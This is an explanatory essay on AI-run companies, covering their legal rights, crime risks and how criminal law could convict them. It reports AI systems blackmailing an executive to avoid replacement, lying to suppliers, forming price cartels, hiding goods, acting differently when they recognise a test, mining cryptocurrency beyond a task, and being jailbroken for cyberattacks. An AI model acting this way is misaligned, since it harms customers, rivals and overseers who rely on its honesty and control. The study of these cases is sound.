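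Recent opinions suggest that judges will hesitate to treat an AI-run company's output as protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to an AI system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, though the company could still rely on its users' right to receive speech. Neither case involved a company without people, and neither settles the question. But a company with human owners can already struggle to claim its software's words as speech, and a company with no owners would have a harder time.

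Property is the most secure of these rights. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and courts have long applied this to companies. If a state could seize a memberless LLC's assets at will, the company's creditors, workers and customers would suffer, even though it has no owner. The most likely result therefore seems to be the middle course that Bayern and colleagues sketched, which protects a company's property but not its political speech.

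A company's right to fair procedure could matter more than its right to speak. Delaware's draft would let officials order an AIC dissolved on reasonable suspicion, with no appeal to a court. An AIC could argue that this takes its property without due process. Its member could make much the same argument, so the state would gain little by persuading a judge that the AIC itself had no rights.

*Hale v. Henkel* also held that a company has no right to withhold evidence that might incriminate it. A human manager who commits fraud can still refuse to testify about it. An AI manager has no such right, so investigators could demand its entire record, if someone had kept it.

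| Power | Legal basis in the United States | Where a human being is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Make contracts | UETA section 14 and E-SIGN | Only if the other side insists, or the law requires a handwritten signature or a notary |
| Open a bank account | Federal due diligence rule | One individual who controls the company, and one who certifies the details |
| Get a tax number | IRS application rules | A responsible party, and an individual to sign the form |
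| Hold cryptocurrency | The company's ordinary right to own property | None to hold it, but usually someone to turn it into dollars |
| Sue | State company law; § 81-702 of Delaware's draft for AICs | A lawyer, and for an AIC also its member, acting through an individual |
| Defend a lawsuit | State company law and court rules | A lawyer, a witness, and usually someone at the registered agent's office |
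| Claim constitutional rights | Supreme Court decisions on companies | Probably none for property; owners for religion; unsettled for political speech |

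## Whether removing people makes crime and violence more likely

LoPucki predicted that companies run by software would succeed first in crime. His prediction rests on several separate claims about what people do inside a company, and experiments and fraud statistics now provide evidence on most of them.

People make it harder for a company to commit crimes because they fear prison, sometimes refuse orders, report wrongdoing, make mistakes that expose a scheme, and can tell investigators what they saw. But people also steal out of greed, hurt others in anger, and commit or conceal crimes out of loyalty to a gang. Replacing them with AI may remove these dangers as well as the restraints.

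### The dangers that leave with the people

The clearest gain from running a company without staff is that no employee can steal from it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. The investigators estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year. This is a guess, and people who investigate fraud may guess high, but even a fraction of that amount would be a substantial saving. Outsiders could still trick the AI system, as The Wall Street Journal's reporters did with forged papers.

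This gain goes to the company's owners and creditors, whereas LoPucki worries about harm to everyone else. Greed can still drive that harm after the staff are gone, because a founder can tell an AI agent to make as much money as possible, and the agent will not stop once it has made enough.

Taking people out of companies would prevent few killings committed in anger, because these often arise between people who know each other, in quarrels unrelated to a company's business.

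Loyalty matters more, because colleagues can be accomplices as well as witnesses. In ACFE's survey, frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person, so adding people is not always a safeguard. However, the survey includes only discovered frauds, so it can't show how often a scheme collapsed because one member backed out. An AI agent has no gang to be loyal to, but copies of one program might cooperate more reliably than any gang if they shared a goal, like the second pair of twins that Arbel and colleagues describe.

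### Fear of punishment

Employers in the survey referred 54 per cent of cases to the police or prosecutors, and 72 per cent of those referrals led to a conviction. Someone who steals from an employer and gets caught therefore has good reason to fear a criminal record. These figures are little help in judging crimes that a company commits for its own benefit, because the company is unlikely to report them. Prison may deter managers much less than LoPucki assumes.

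An AI agent cannot go to prison, but its operator can threaten to shut it down. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suggests this threat can backfire. In that 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to an imaginary company's email. In one version, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

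Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96 per cent blackmail rate does not show how often an agent in real use would blackmail someone. The models are also more than a year old. The result still counts against the idea that the threat of shutdown can simply replace the threat of prison. It fits Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI with nothing to lose has a reason to act first.

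### Refusing a dishonest order

A dishonest manager usually needs other people to carry out orders, and some of them will refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and AI models refuse dishonest orders. It used a standard test of honesty in which someone sees ten rolls of a die and reports the results, earning one cent for each point reported, so they can earn more by falsely claiming sixes.

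The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report the rolls for them. Another 975 people, who were paid for following the instructions, acted as agents, and so did GPT-4. When told to report honestly, both the people and GPT-4 nearly always did. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4 usually complied, while about half of the people refused and reported the true rolls.

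In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it as tax, which went to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die-roll experiment.

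The models still complied more often than people when the researchers swapped the die-roll instructions, giving people those meant for machines and machines those meant for people, so the difference did not come from the way people address machines. Warnings helped somewhat. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness changed GPT-4's behaviour but left the other three models mostly compliant in the die-roll test. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's own instructions. Such prohibitions would help only if a company's founder were honest enough to add them, and they would cover only the kinds of fraud the founder thought of.

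The experiment may exaggerate how often employees refuse. A participant who disobeyed gave up a little money and never had to see the other person again, whereas an employee might lose a salary. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages no longer describe the best systems. The study still shows that whether a model refuses depends on its training and instructions, and that a company cannot count on refusal by default.

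Another part of the study is even more relevant to AI-run companies, because their founders may set a goal and then leave. Köbis and colleagues assigned 597 people either to report the die rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

| How the participant controlled the reports | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
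| Wrote an exact rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without saying how to get it. LoPucki's founder, who tells a program only to maximise returns, makes the same kind of request on a larger scale. Such a founder need not be a criminal or even think about crime. When the researchers let people choose an agent by its past reports, people preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If founders choose AI managers in the same way, some companies will have dishonest managers even though nobody told them to be dishonest.

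### Reporting wrongdoing and leaving traces

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, and so exposed roughly 24 per cent of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55). A company with no employees would lose this source of detection, but it would still have customers and suppliers, whose tips exposed about 14 per cent.

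All of these were frauds against the employer. Employees may expose a smaller share of their company's own crimes than of thefts from it, because reporting a thieving colleague helps the company, while reporting the company puts their job at risk. But customers have almost no way of noticing some crimes, such as secret price-fixing, so an insider may be the only possible informant.

Software could take over some of this work. Automated transaction monitoring first detected only 3 per cent of the frauds, but those frauds had typically lasted 7 months, compared with 12 months for frauds revealed by tips. An AI-run company records nearly everything it does in digital form, so monitoring might work better there than in an ordinary business. Somebody outside the company would still have to run the monitor and act on its alerts.

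AI agents can also report one another. In a simulation that Andon Labs ran in July 2026, models from different developers operated rival vending machines and could write to a "management" address. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to nothing overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report the matter. When Opus cut its own price to $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded punishment for Opus.

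Sol's complaint was hypocritical, but a tip can be just as useful to an investigator when its motive is selfish. The managers in the simulation never acted on any complaint. The episode also suggests that conspiracies between different AI systems may break down easily, since this one ended when a member saw a profit in breaking it. A conspiracy among ten companies run by copies of one model might last longer.

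In an ACFE survey, 84 per cent of human fraudsters had shown at least one warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. An AI agent never takes holidays, so colleagues or auditors would have to look for other signs. It may leave better ones, because it may write down plans that few human managers would put in writing. In a test in September 2026, xAI's Grok 4.7 received shipments twice by mistake and wrote into its own notes, as a policy, that it should hide them.

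### How AI agents behave when they run a business

The best evidence on how current models treat customers, suppliers and rivals comes from Andon Labs' simulations. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, finds suppliers by email, and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

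Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three newly released models and compares them with earlier ones. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. This rule excludes honest errors, which are common.

| Model | Average final balance, working alone | Conduct |
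|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

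Some of the lies took planning. Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price.

Only some of this conduct is criminal. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes deviant conduct, which departs from accepted norms, unlawful conduct, which breaks a rule or a contract, and criminal conduct, which the criminal law punishes. Inventing a rival's quote is deviant and could be unlawful if the supplier relied on it. Agreeing on prices with competitors is a crime in the United States. The simulations therefore show that some models, without being told to, will do things for profit that could put a human manager in prison.

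GPT-6 Astra earned the most and was the only model that never lied, so the results do not show that a company has to be dishonest to get rich. Running Astra for a simulated year costs $810, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, but Astra remains slightly ahead after these fees ($14,705 against $14,324). That difference is too small to mean much over six runs each, but the result still casts doubt on the belief that competition will always favour the most ruthless software. The balances in the table also come from runs without rivals, so they do not show whether cartels are profitable.

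The models' conduct has also changed from one release to the next, and it has not steadily improved. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as better behaved than its predecessors, with fewer cartels and no deception that the testers could find, though it earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that some of the misconduct had returned. In a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 then colluded in every Arena game, and Opus 5.5 in none.

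Past good conduct is weaker evidence of future good conduct for an AI-run company than for an ordinary one. Updating the AI model may make it behave more or less ethically overnight, while the company's name, bank account and customers stay the same. When an ordinary company replaces its human manager, it can usually check the new manager's record.

Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how harmful it is. If that is right, training has given the model something like an aversion to getting caught, and it would show less restraint where nobody was checking.

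### What a simulation can show

A model may behave differently in a test it recognises than in a real shop. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled the paper that described it. Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and complaints as possible exam questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

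Fable 5's remark suggests that simulations make models look worse than they are, but Anthropic's blackmail study suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with about 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. Knowing about a test can therefore make a model behave better or worse, so researchers cannot correct the results by assuming that real behaviour always differs in the same direction. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also cautions that the simulation does not prove how Opus 5 would act in a real business.

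Andon Labs has since moved to real trade with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devise their own online businesses and compete for profit. The page listed 15 shops, which had made 12 sales in total and were all losing money. Weak business skills also limit dishonest companies, because a fraud has to find customers and persuade them to pay, but this protection will shrink as models improve.

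### Violence and the people an AI can hire

Software can't physically hurt anyone, so an AI-run company would need people or machines to carry out violence, and a reason to use it. Criminal businesses often use violence because they can't ask a court to collect a debt or enforce a deal. An AI-run company with access to the courts would have less reason to use violence in lawful trade, which supports part of Salib and Goldstein's case for contract rights. In an illegal market, it would have the same reasons as a human gang to intimidate debtors, rivals and witnesses.

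Krook argues that AI agents can already get physical tasks done by hiring people through online job platforms. On RentAHuman, a site that exists for this purpose, agents have asked people to photograph places, attend meetings and taste food. In February 2026 an agent advertised for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Agents can also recruit people for regular jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at Andon Labs' café advertised a barista job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

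An agent could divide a criminal plan into errands that each look innocent. Krook compares this to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan. The participants studied by Köbis and colleagues refused because their instructions were plainly dishonest. People who did not know the purpose of their errands would have no reason to refuse, so their conscience would not protect anyone. Whether a worker had committed a crime would also depend largely on what that worker knew.

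Human criminals have long hidden their plans from the people who help them. An AI agent could do this more easily, recruiting and instructing many strangers at once without meeting them. But each stranger is also a witness with a phone, a payment record and a message history, and may become suspicious partway through the job. A gang leader can choose people who have proved they will keep quiet, while an agent on a public job site hires whoever answers. The jobs that Krook describes on RentAHuman are harmless, and some users call the site a scam. These jobs show that an agent can hire people for physical work, but they are weak evidence that one could organise an attack.

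Software can also contribute to violence by encouraging someone who already has a motive. In 2021 a mentally ill man told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later found him on royal grounds with a crossbow and arrested him. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Nobody had designed the chatbot to encourage violence, and no company stood to gain from it. The case shows a risk of persuasive software in general and has little to do with who runs a company.

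### The checks that remain

A company run without people still faces at least three checks that an ordinary criminal business does not face in the same form. The AI model may refuse to take part in a crime, its provider may cut off service, and investigators may learn what it did from its activity logs.

Refusals are unreliable even for violence. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as people planning attacks. Krook reports that eight of the ten gave assistance in more than half of their responses. Users can also get around a model's safeguards by disguising a request, which is called jailbreaking. Still, unreliable refusals can disrupt a plan that needs many steps. If a model refused one harmful step in ten, independently each time, a plan with 20 such steps would have about a 12 per cent chance of avoiding a refusal. A persistent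 user could rephrase and try again, so the real protection is smaller.

A provider can withdraw a model altogether. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The hackers had jailbroken Claude to get past its refusals, and it then did most of the work on its own. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but only after the hackers had done some harm.

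An AI-run company that lost its model would in effect lose its manager and all its office staff at once, and no police force can do that to a human gang. The company might recover by opening an account under another name or switching providers, if somebody had prepared for this. Krook points out that a team of agents may also combine models from several developers, none of which would see the whole plan.

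Logs may be the most valuable of the three checks. Investigators who suspect a human manager of lying have to infer what the manager knew, but the logs showed Andon Labs the true price, the model's calculation of the false one and the email that followed. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Courts can order companies to preserve chat records, as one did in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

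Logs are useful only once someone has a reason to read them, though. In an ordinary company, that reason can come from an employee who notices a fraud, understands it and decides to report it. An AI-run company with good logs might therefore be easier to investigate than an ordinary company but slower to come under suspicion.

### What downloadable models change

All three checks are weaker when the company uses a downloadable model, which anyone can copy and run on their own machines. There is no provider to close the account. The operator can retrain the model to refuse less, and can delete the logs or never keep any. Krook adds that such a model may require no user account, so investigators may be unable to find out who instructed it.

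A downloadable model can be at least as honest as other models on release. In the die-roll experiment, Llama 3.3, the only downloadable model of the four, carried out 79 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, compared with 98 per cent for each of the other three. The important difference is that the developer of a downloadable model cannot correct or withdraw the copies people already have.

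Downloadable models also fit Bayern's design for a company that owns itself. A shop that ran such a model on its own computers would not need a developer's continued service, as Luna does. It would still depend on outsiders for electricity, repairs, internet access and a bank account. The power to stop it would pass from an AI developer, which can see what the model writes, to businesses that see only payments and traffic.

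The risk therefore depends heavily on the founder and the model. If an honest founder runs a shop with a closely monitored model, the shop might see less crime than it would with human staff, because it has no employees who could steal and it keeps better records. If a founder wants a criminal business and retrains a downloadable model for that purpose, the company would lose nearly every internal check. LoPucki's prediction is much more plausible for the second company than for the first.

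### Crimes with AI and crimes by a company nobody controls

Reports of "AI crime" mix different kinds of crime. Campedelli uses a classification by the criminologist Keith Hayward and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who distinguish crimes with AI, in which people use it as a tool; crimes against AI, in which people attack or corrupt an AI system; and crimes by AI, in which the system's autonomy plays a part.

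In the best-documented serious cases, people used AI to commit crimes. The hackers who used Claude chose their targets. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning it. People intended the crimes in both cases, so removing human managers from companies would have made no difference. These cases show that AI can make criminals more capable, but they are not evidence that AI-run companies turn to crime.

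Other cases come closer to crimes by AI. Campedelli mentions a program, reported in 2015, that bought illegal goods online, and experiments in which trading programs manipulated markets. Krook describes an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that went outside its assigned task during training and began to mine cryptocurrency. In February 2026 another agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. This was deviant in Campedelli's sense, though not obviously a crime.

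Even in these cases, a person or an ordinary organisation had started the software and could switch it off, so none was a crime by a company that nobody controlled. That is weak reassurance, because outsiders might not recognise such a crime if it happened. The company's registration could name a founder who had since left, its bank could have an old form naming someone in control, and its victims would have dealt with it only by email. The police would probably treat the case as an ordinary fraud and start by looking for the person behind it.

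## Whether criminal law can convict and punish a company with no people

If police found only a company run by software behind a fraud, prosecutors would have to charge the company itself. American and British courts have convicted companies for more than a century, but for serious crimes they have nearly always relied on what a person in the company did and thought.

A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. Luna sends a supplier a forged bank letter, receives $50,000 worth of candles on credit, and writes in its notes that the shop will never pay for them. Nobody at Andon Labs knows about this. A human manager who did the same would be guilty of fraud, and an American prosecutor could probably get the manager's company convicted too.

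### How courts convict companies now

American federal courts hold a company guilty if an employee or agent committed the crime within the scope of their work and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this rule, called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), in *New York Central v. United States* (1909), after a railway's managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The employee can be junior, and the company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. For serious crimes, many states follow the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, and hold a company guilty only if its board or a senior manager committed, ordered or recklessly tolerated the crime.

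Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew.

English courts traditionally looked for guilt in a company's "directing mind and will", which usually meant its directors. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price for washing powder because the manager at fault ran only one of its shops. Parliament loosened this test in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. For economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, a company is now guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends the test to all offences. The 2023 act defines a senior manager as an "individual"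 who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business.

Parliament has also created offences of failing to prevent a crime. Under one in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a fraud intended to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. A large organisation meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. A company with no staff would therefore count as large only if it exceeded both financial thresholds. A similar offence for bribery, in force since 2011, covers companies of any size.

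### Where each test fails

Diamantis co-wrote the 2017 argument against electronic persons with Bryson and Grant. On Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he explains that the American inquiry into a company's guilt stops when it reaches an algorithm, because an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state of its own.

In the case of the forged letter, an American court would find no employee or agent who intended the fraud, and combining what Andon Labs' staff knew about it would yield nothing. A British court would find that Luna does a senior manager's work but is not an individual. The offence of failing to prevent fraud would not apply even if the company were large, because a person must first have committed the fraud. Corporate manslaughter, the British offence for deaths that an organisation causes, requires a serious failing by senior management, which the statute also defines as persons.

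Prosecutors have already faced a version of this problem. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, Diamantis says the prosecutor reportedly declined to bring a case because no individual Uber employee had the state of mind that manslaughter requires. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but an AI-run company might have no person in a similar role to charge.

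Some crimes need no guilty mind. For example, a shop can be guilty of selling unsafe food even if nobody there knew it was unsafe. A company with no people could already be guilty of such an offence if the sale counts as the company's own act. Even this is uncertain, according to *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021), because liability requires an act and the law has been built on the assumption that only people act. Bayern's operating agreement makes the program's outputs the company's decisions. This would help the prosecutor by establishing what the company did, but it would not establish that the company had a guilty mind.

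### Treating software as part of the company's mind

Diamantis expects the gap to widen unless the law changes. A company that is liable for its employees' crimes but not for its software's has a reason to replace employees with software before the software has been tested for safety, which takes years. His examples are a bank's program that trades on inside information and rival shops' programs that settle on the same high prices.

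Diamantis wants courts to treat a company the same way whether employees or algorithms do the work. His earlier article, *Corporate Criminal Minds*, proposed that juries stop looking for a guilty employee and infer the company's state of mind from its conduct and the circumstances, as they do with a human defendant. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis 2020) applies the idea to software, drawing on a philosophical theory that a person's mind includes the aids they think with, such as a calculator. Courts would sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems. In the candle case, the jury could convict the company based on the forged letter, the unpaid bill and the note planning not to pay, just as it would convict a human shopkeeper on that evidence.

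The word "sometimes" matters because a company's servers may hold millions of messages that no person or program has ever used. A fair version of the rule would require proof that the AI system had used the fact in question.

Courts would also need to decide which software counts as a company's own. Diamantis (2022) proposes in *Employed Algorithms* that a company should answer for an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. Andon Labs meets both conditions with Luna. In Bayern's self-owning LLC, however, the program controls the company, so a defence lawyer could argue that the company does not control the program. The extended-mind theory fits this case better, because the program would be the company's only mind.

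Even a sympathetic court might leave such a change to the legislature. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) proposes criteria for rules that hold one party liable for harm caused by an algorithm, including that they produce good outcomes and have a realistic chance of adoption. Most available models fail these criteria, according to the paper. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* suggests that AI may nonetheless push the law towards judging companies as wholes, with managers' personal fault mattering only marginally.

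### Convicting the AI itself

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, proposed three ways of applying criminal law to AI in a 2010 article:

- **Innocent agent:** If someone programs a robot to burn down a factory, the programmer is the arsonist, and the robot is like a child whom an adult sends to steal.
- **Natural and probable consequence:** If nobody planned the crime but a reasonable programmer or user would have foreseen it, that person may be liable for their carelessness.
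- **Direct liability:** If the AI system carried out the act and had the required knowledge or intent, a court could convict the AI, along with any guilty human.

Only direct liability of the AI would work where no human was at fault. Even then, the company could not be convicted unless another rule attributed the AI's crime to it.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examine whether punishing an AI directly could be justified. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program bought random items, including ecstasy pills, from an illegal online market. Swiss authorities seized the program and its purchases but charged nobody. Abbott and Sarch distinguish AI crimes that can be reduced to some person's fault from "irreducible" ones that cannot, and only the irreducible ones leave a gap in the law.

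In "Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction", Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch reject punishing AI, though they think a coherent case can be made for it. The law already punishes companies, which have no minds apart from their people, and it already punishes some conduct without proof of fault. Destroying a valuable AI system might make other developers more careful, and a conviction would publicly condemn what happened. But punishing AI could also have serious drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the crimes that people can commit, perhaps with wider civil liability.

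In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also oppose attributing criminal intent to an AI system, arguing that punishment requires something people can meaningfully blame. Their experiments nonetheless suggest that a jury could see purpose in an AI agent's actions. When the researchers put obstacles in a programming task, the agents almost never repeated a failed command and usually tried another approach. Courts treat this kind of adjustment as a sign of deliberate conduct in people. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits that nobody had given them.

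The objection about blame is weaker when the defendant is a company, because courts already fine companies without assuming they feel guilt. A legislature could therefore adopt Diamantis's rule for companies without accepting that Luna can commit a crime.

### Delaware's presumption of intent

The Delaware General Assembly's draft tries to supply the required mental state by statute. Section 81-103 presumes that an AIC knows whatever information its AI agent holds or can derive, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. The presumption of intent covers only the agent, so a prosecutor would still need a rule that attributes the agent's intent to the AIC. The manager's status as the AIC's legal agent would help.

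The draft does not say whether these presumptions apply in criminal trials. Its drafters evidently thought that an AIC might be prosecuted, because the draft lets a dissolved AIC defend criminal proceedings while it winds up its affairs.

A prosecutor probably could not rely on the presumption of intent to win a conviction, because American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the judge in a homicide trial had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held that instruction unconstitutional, because jurors might have believed that they had to find intent or that the defendant had to disprove it. Delaware's wording is very similar. A judge could tell jurors that they may infer intent from an AI agent's conduct, but would not need § 81-103 to do so.

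Keeping the presumption out of criminal trials also prevents ordinary trade from looking like assault. An AIC that sold 100,000 kitchen knives to restaurants could foresee that some cooks would cut themselves, so § 81-103 would presume that its manager intended the cuts.

Delaware could instead create an offence for AICs that requires only carelessness, so there would be no need to presume intent. This would not change federal crimes such as wire fraud and price-fixing, because Congress and the federal courts decide what state of mind those crimes require.

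### Proving intent from machine records

If the law allowed courts to find a company's intent in its software, prosecutors would have to prove that intent from the software's records. Hoel and Aguirre expect the number of records to make this very hard. An investigator who read one record a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to read 10 million.

Few investigations would need that. In the candle case, the police would start with one supplier and one delivery, and could search for the forged letter and whatever Luna wrote around the same time. Those notes would be better evidence than a human manager's memory, because memories fade and the manager has every reason to misreport them. Under *Hale v. Henkel*, the company would also have to hand over the notes.

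The size of the archive is a greater problem when a crime consists of many small acts, none suspicious alone. Investigators could use AI systems to search for a pattern, but a defence lawyer could find innocent passages in the same archive. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its decision, so a note about saving money does not prove that the model acted to save money. Hoel and Aguirre demand that AI decisions be readable in court, which would make the records intelligible but not necessarily accurate.

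Records also have to survive until the trial. Under Delaware's draft, an AIC's member may destroy them two years after the AIC leaves the sandbox, but federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. If an AIC committed fraud in the last week of its test, its member could therefore lawfully destroy the evidence about three years before the deadline for charges.

### The people whom prosecutors could still charge

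A founder who creates a company to defraud suppliers is guilty whether or not a court can convict the company. Hallevy's innocent-agent rule covers this case, and Gervais and Nay accept it for simpler AI systems that somebody uses as an instrument. A conspiracy charge might be unavailable, however, because conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and a founder who planned the fraud with only an AI agent has probably not made one.

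LoPucki's founder, who tells a program only to maximise returns, is harder to convict. Gervais and Nay would ask whether the founder was reckless in deploying the software, meaning that the founder knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it. They argue that experiments like theirs make ignorance less believable, because anyone who puts an agent into a competitive negotiation can now be expected to know that it may lie. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court may also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. This might apply to a founder who refused to test an agent for fear of what the tests would show.

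Just Security explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. A founder who was only reckless would therefore not be guilty of many of the crimes that matter most here, including fraud. Gervais and Nay therefore suggest new endangerment offences, which would punish the release of a badly controlled AI system into a high-risk field before it had harmed anyone. They warn that a broad offence could discourage useful work, and think that civil penalties will often suit AI-related harm better.

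Krook would extend liability further, to users and developers. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would commit a separate offence if they knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards. Developers would be held responsible for public harm and systemic risks through strict liability and corporate governance rules. At present, according to Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, a developer facing a charge might argue that its conduct was too remote a cause of the crime. The argument would be stronger if a customer had retrained the model.

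Krook would also make the people whom AI agents hire strictly liable for commonly known risks. This seems harsh on a courier who carries a sealed parcel, and the existing rule, which depends mainly on what the worker knew, is fairer. English law already reaches anyone who knowingly helps or encourages a crime, and can punish them as if they had committed it themselves. In *R v Gianetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal thought that a man who replies "oh goody" when told that someone intends to kill his wife could be giving enough encouragement, but an AI agent that wrote the same words would have no guilty mind in law.

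The remaining person to prosecute is the one paid to pose as a director. American courts can convict a manager of some public-welfare offences without proof that he knew about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. A nominee director who could not overrule the AI system could argue that he had no such power. Prosecutors might do better to charge him with lying to the bank about who ran the company. A law that required the accountable human to have real control would remove that defence and give would-be nominees a reason to refuse.

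### When a penalty deters

In the standard economic model of crime, which the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, a penalty deters when the expected loss is greater than the gain:

probability of detection and conviction × penalty > gain from the crime

Suppose that a fraud would bring in $2 million and prosecutors have a 20 per cent chance of detecting and proving it. A convicted company must give up the $2 million and pay a $4 million fine, since federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain. The owner of the human-run company also manages it and would go to prison, and would pay $5 million to avoid that. Apart from the rule on fines, the details of this example are invented.

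| Invented example | Loss if convicted | Expected loss at 20% | Is it deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run company with $10 million | $6 million, plus prison worth $5 million | $2.2 million | Yes |
| AI-run company with $10 million | $6 million | $1.2 million | No |
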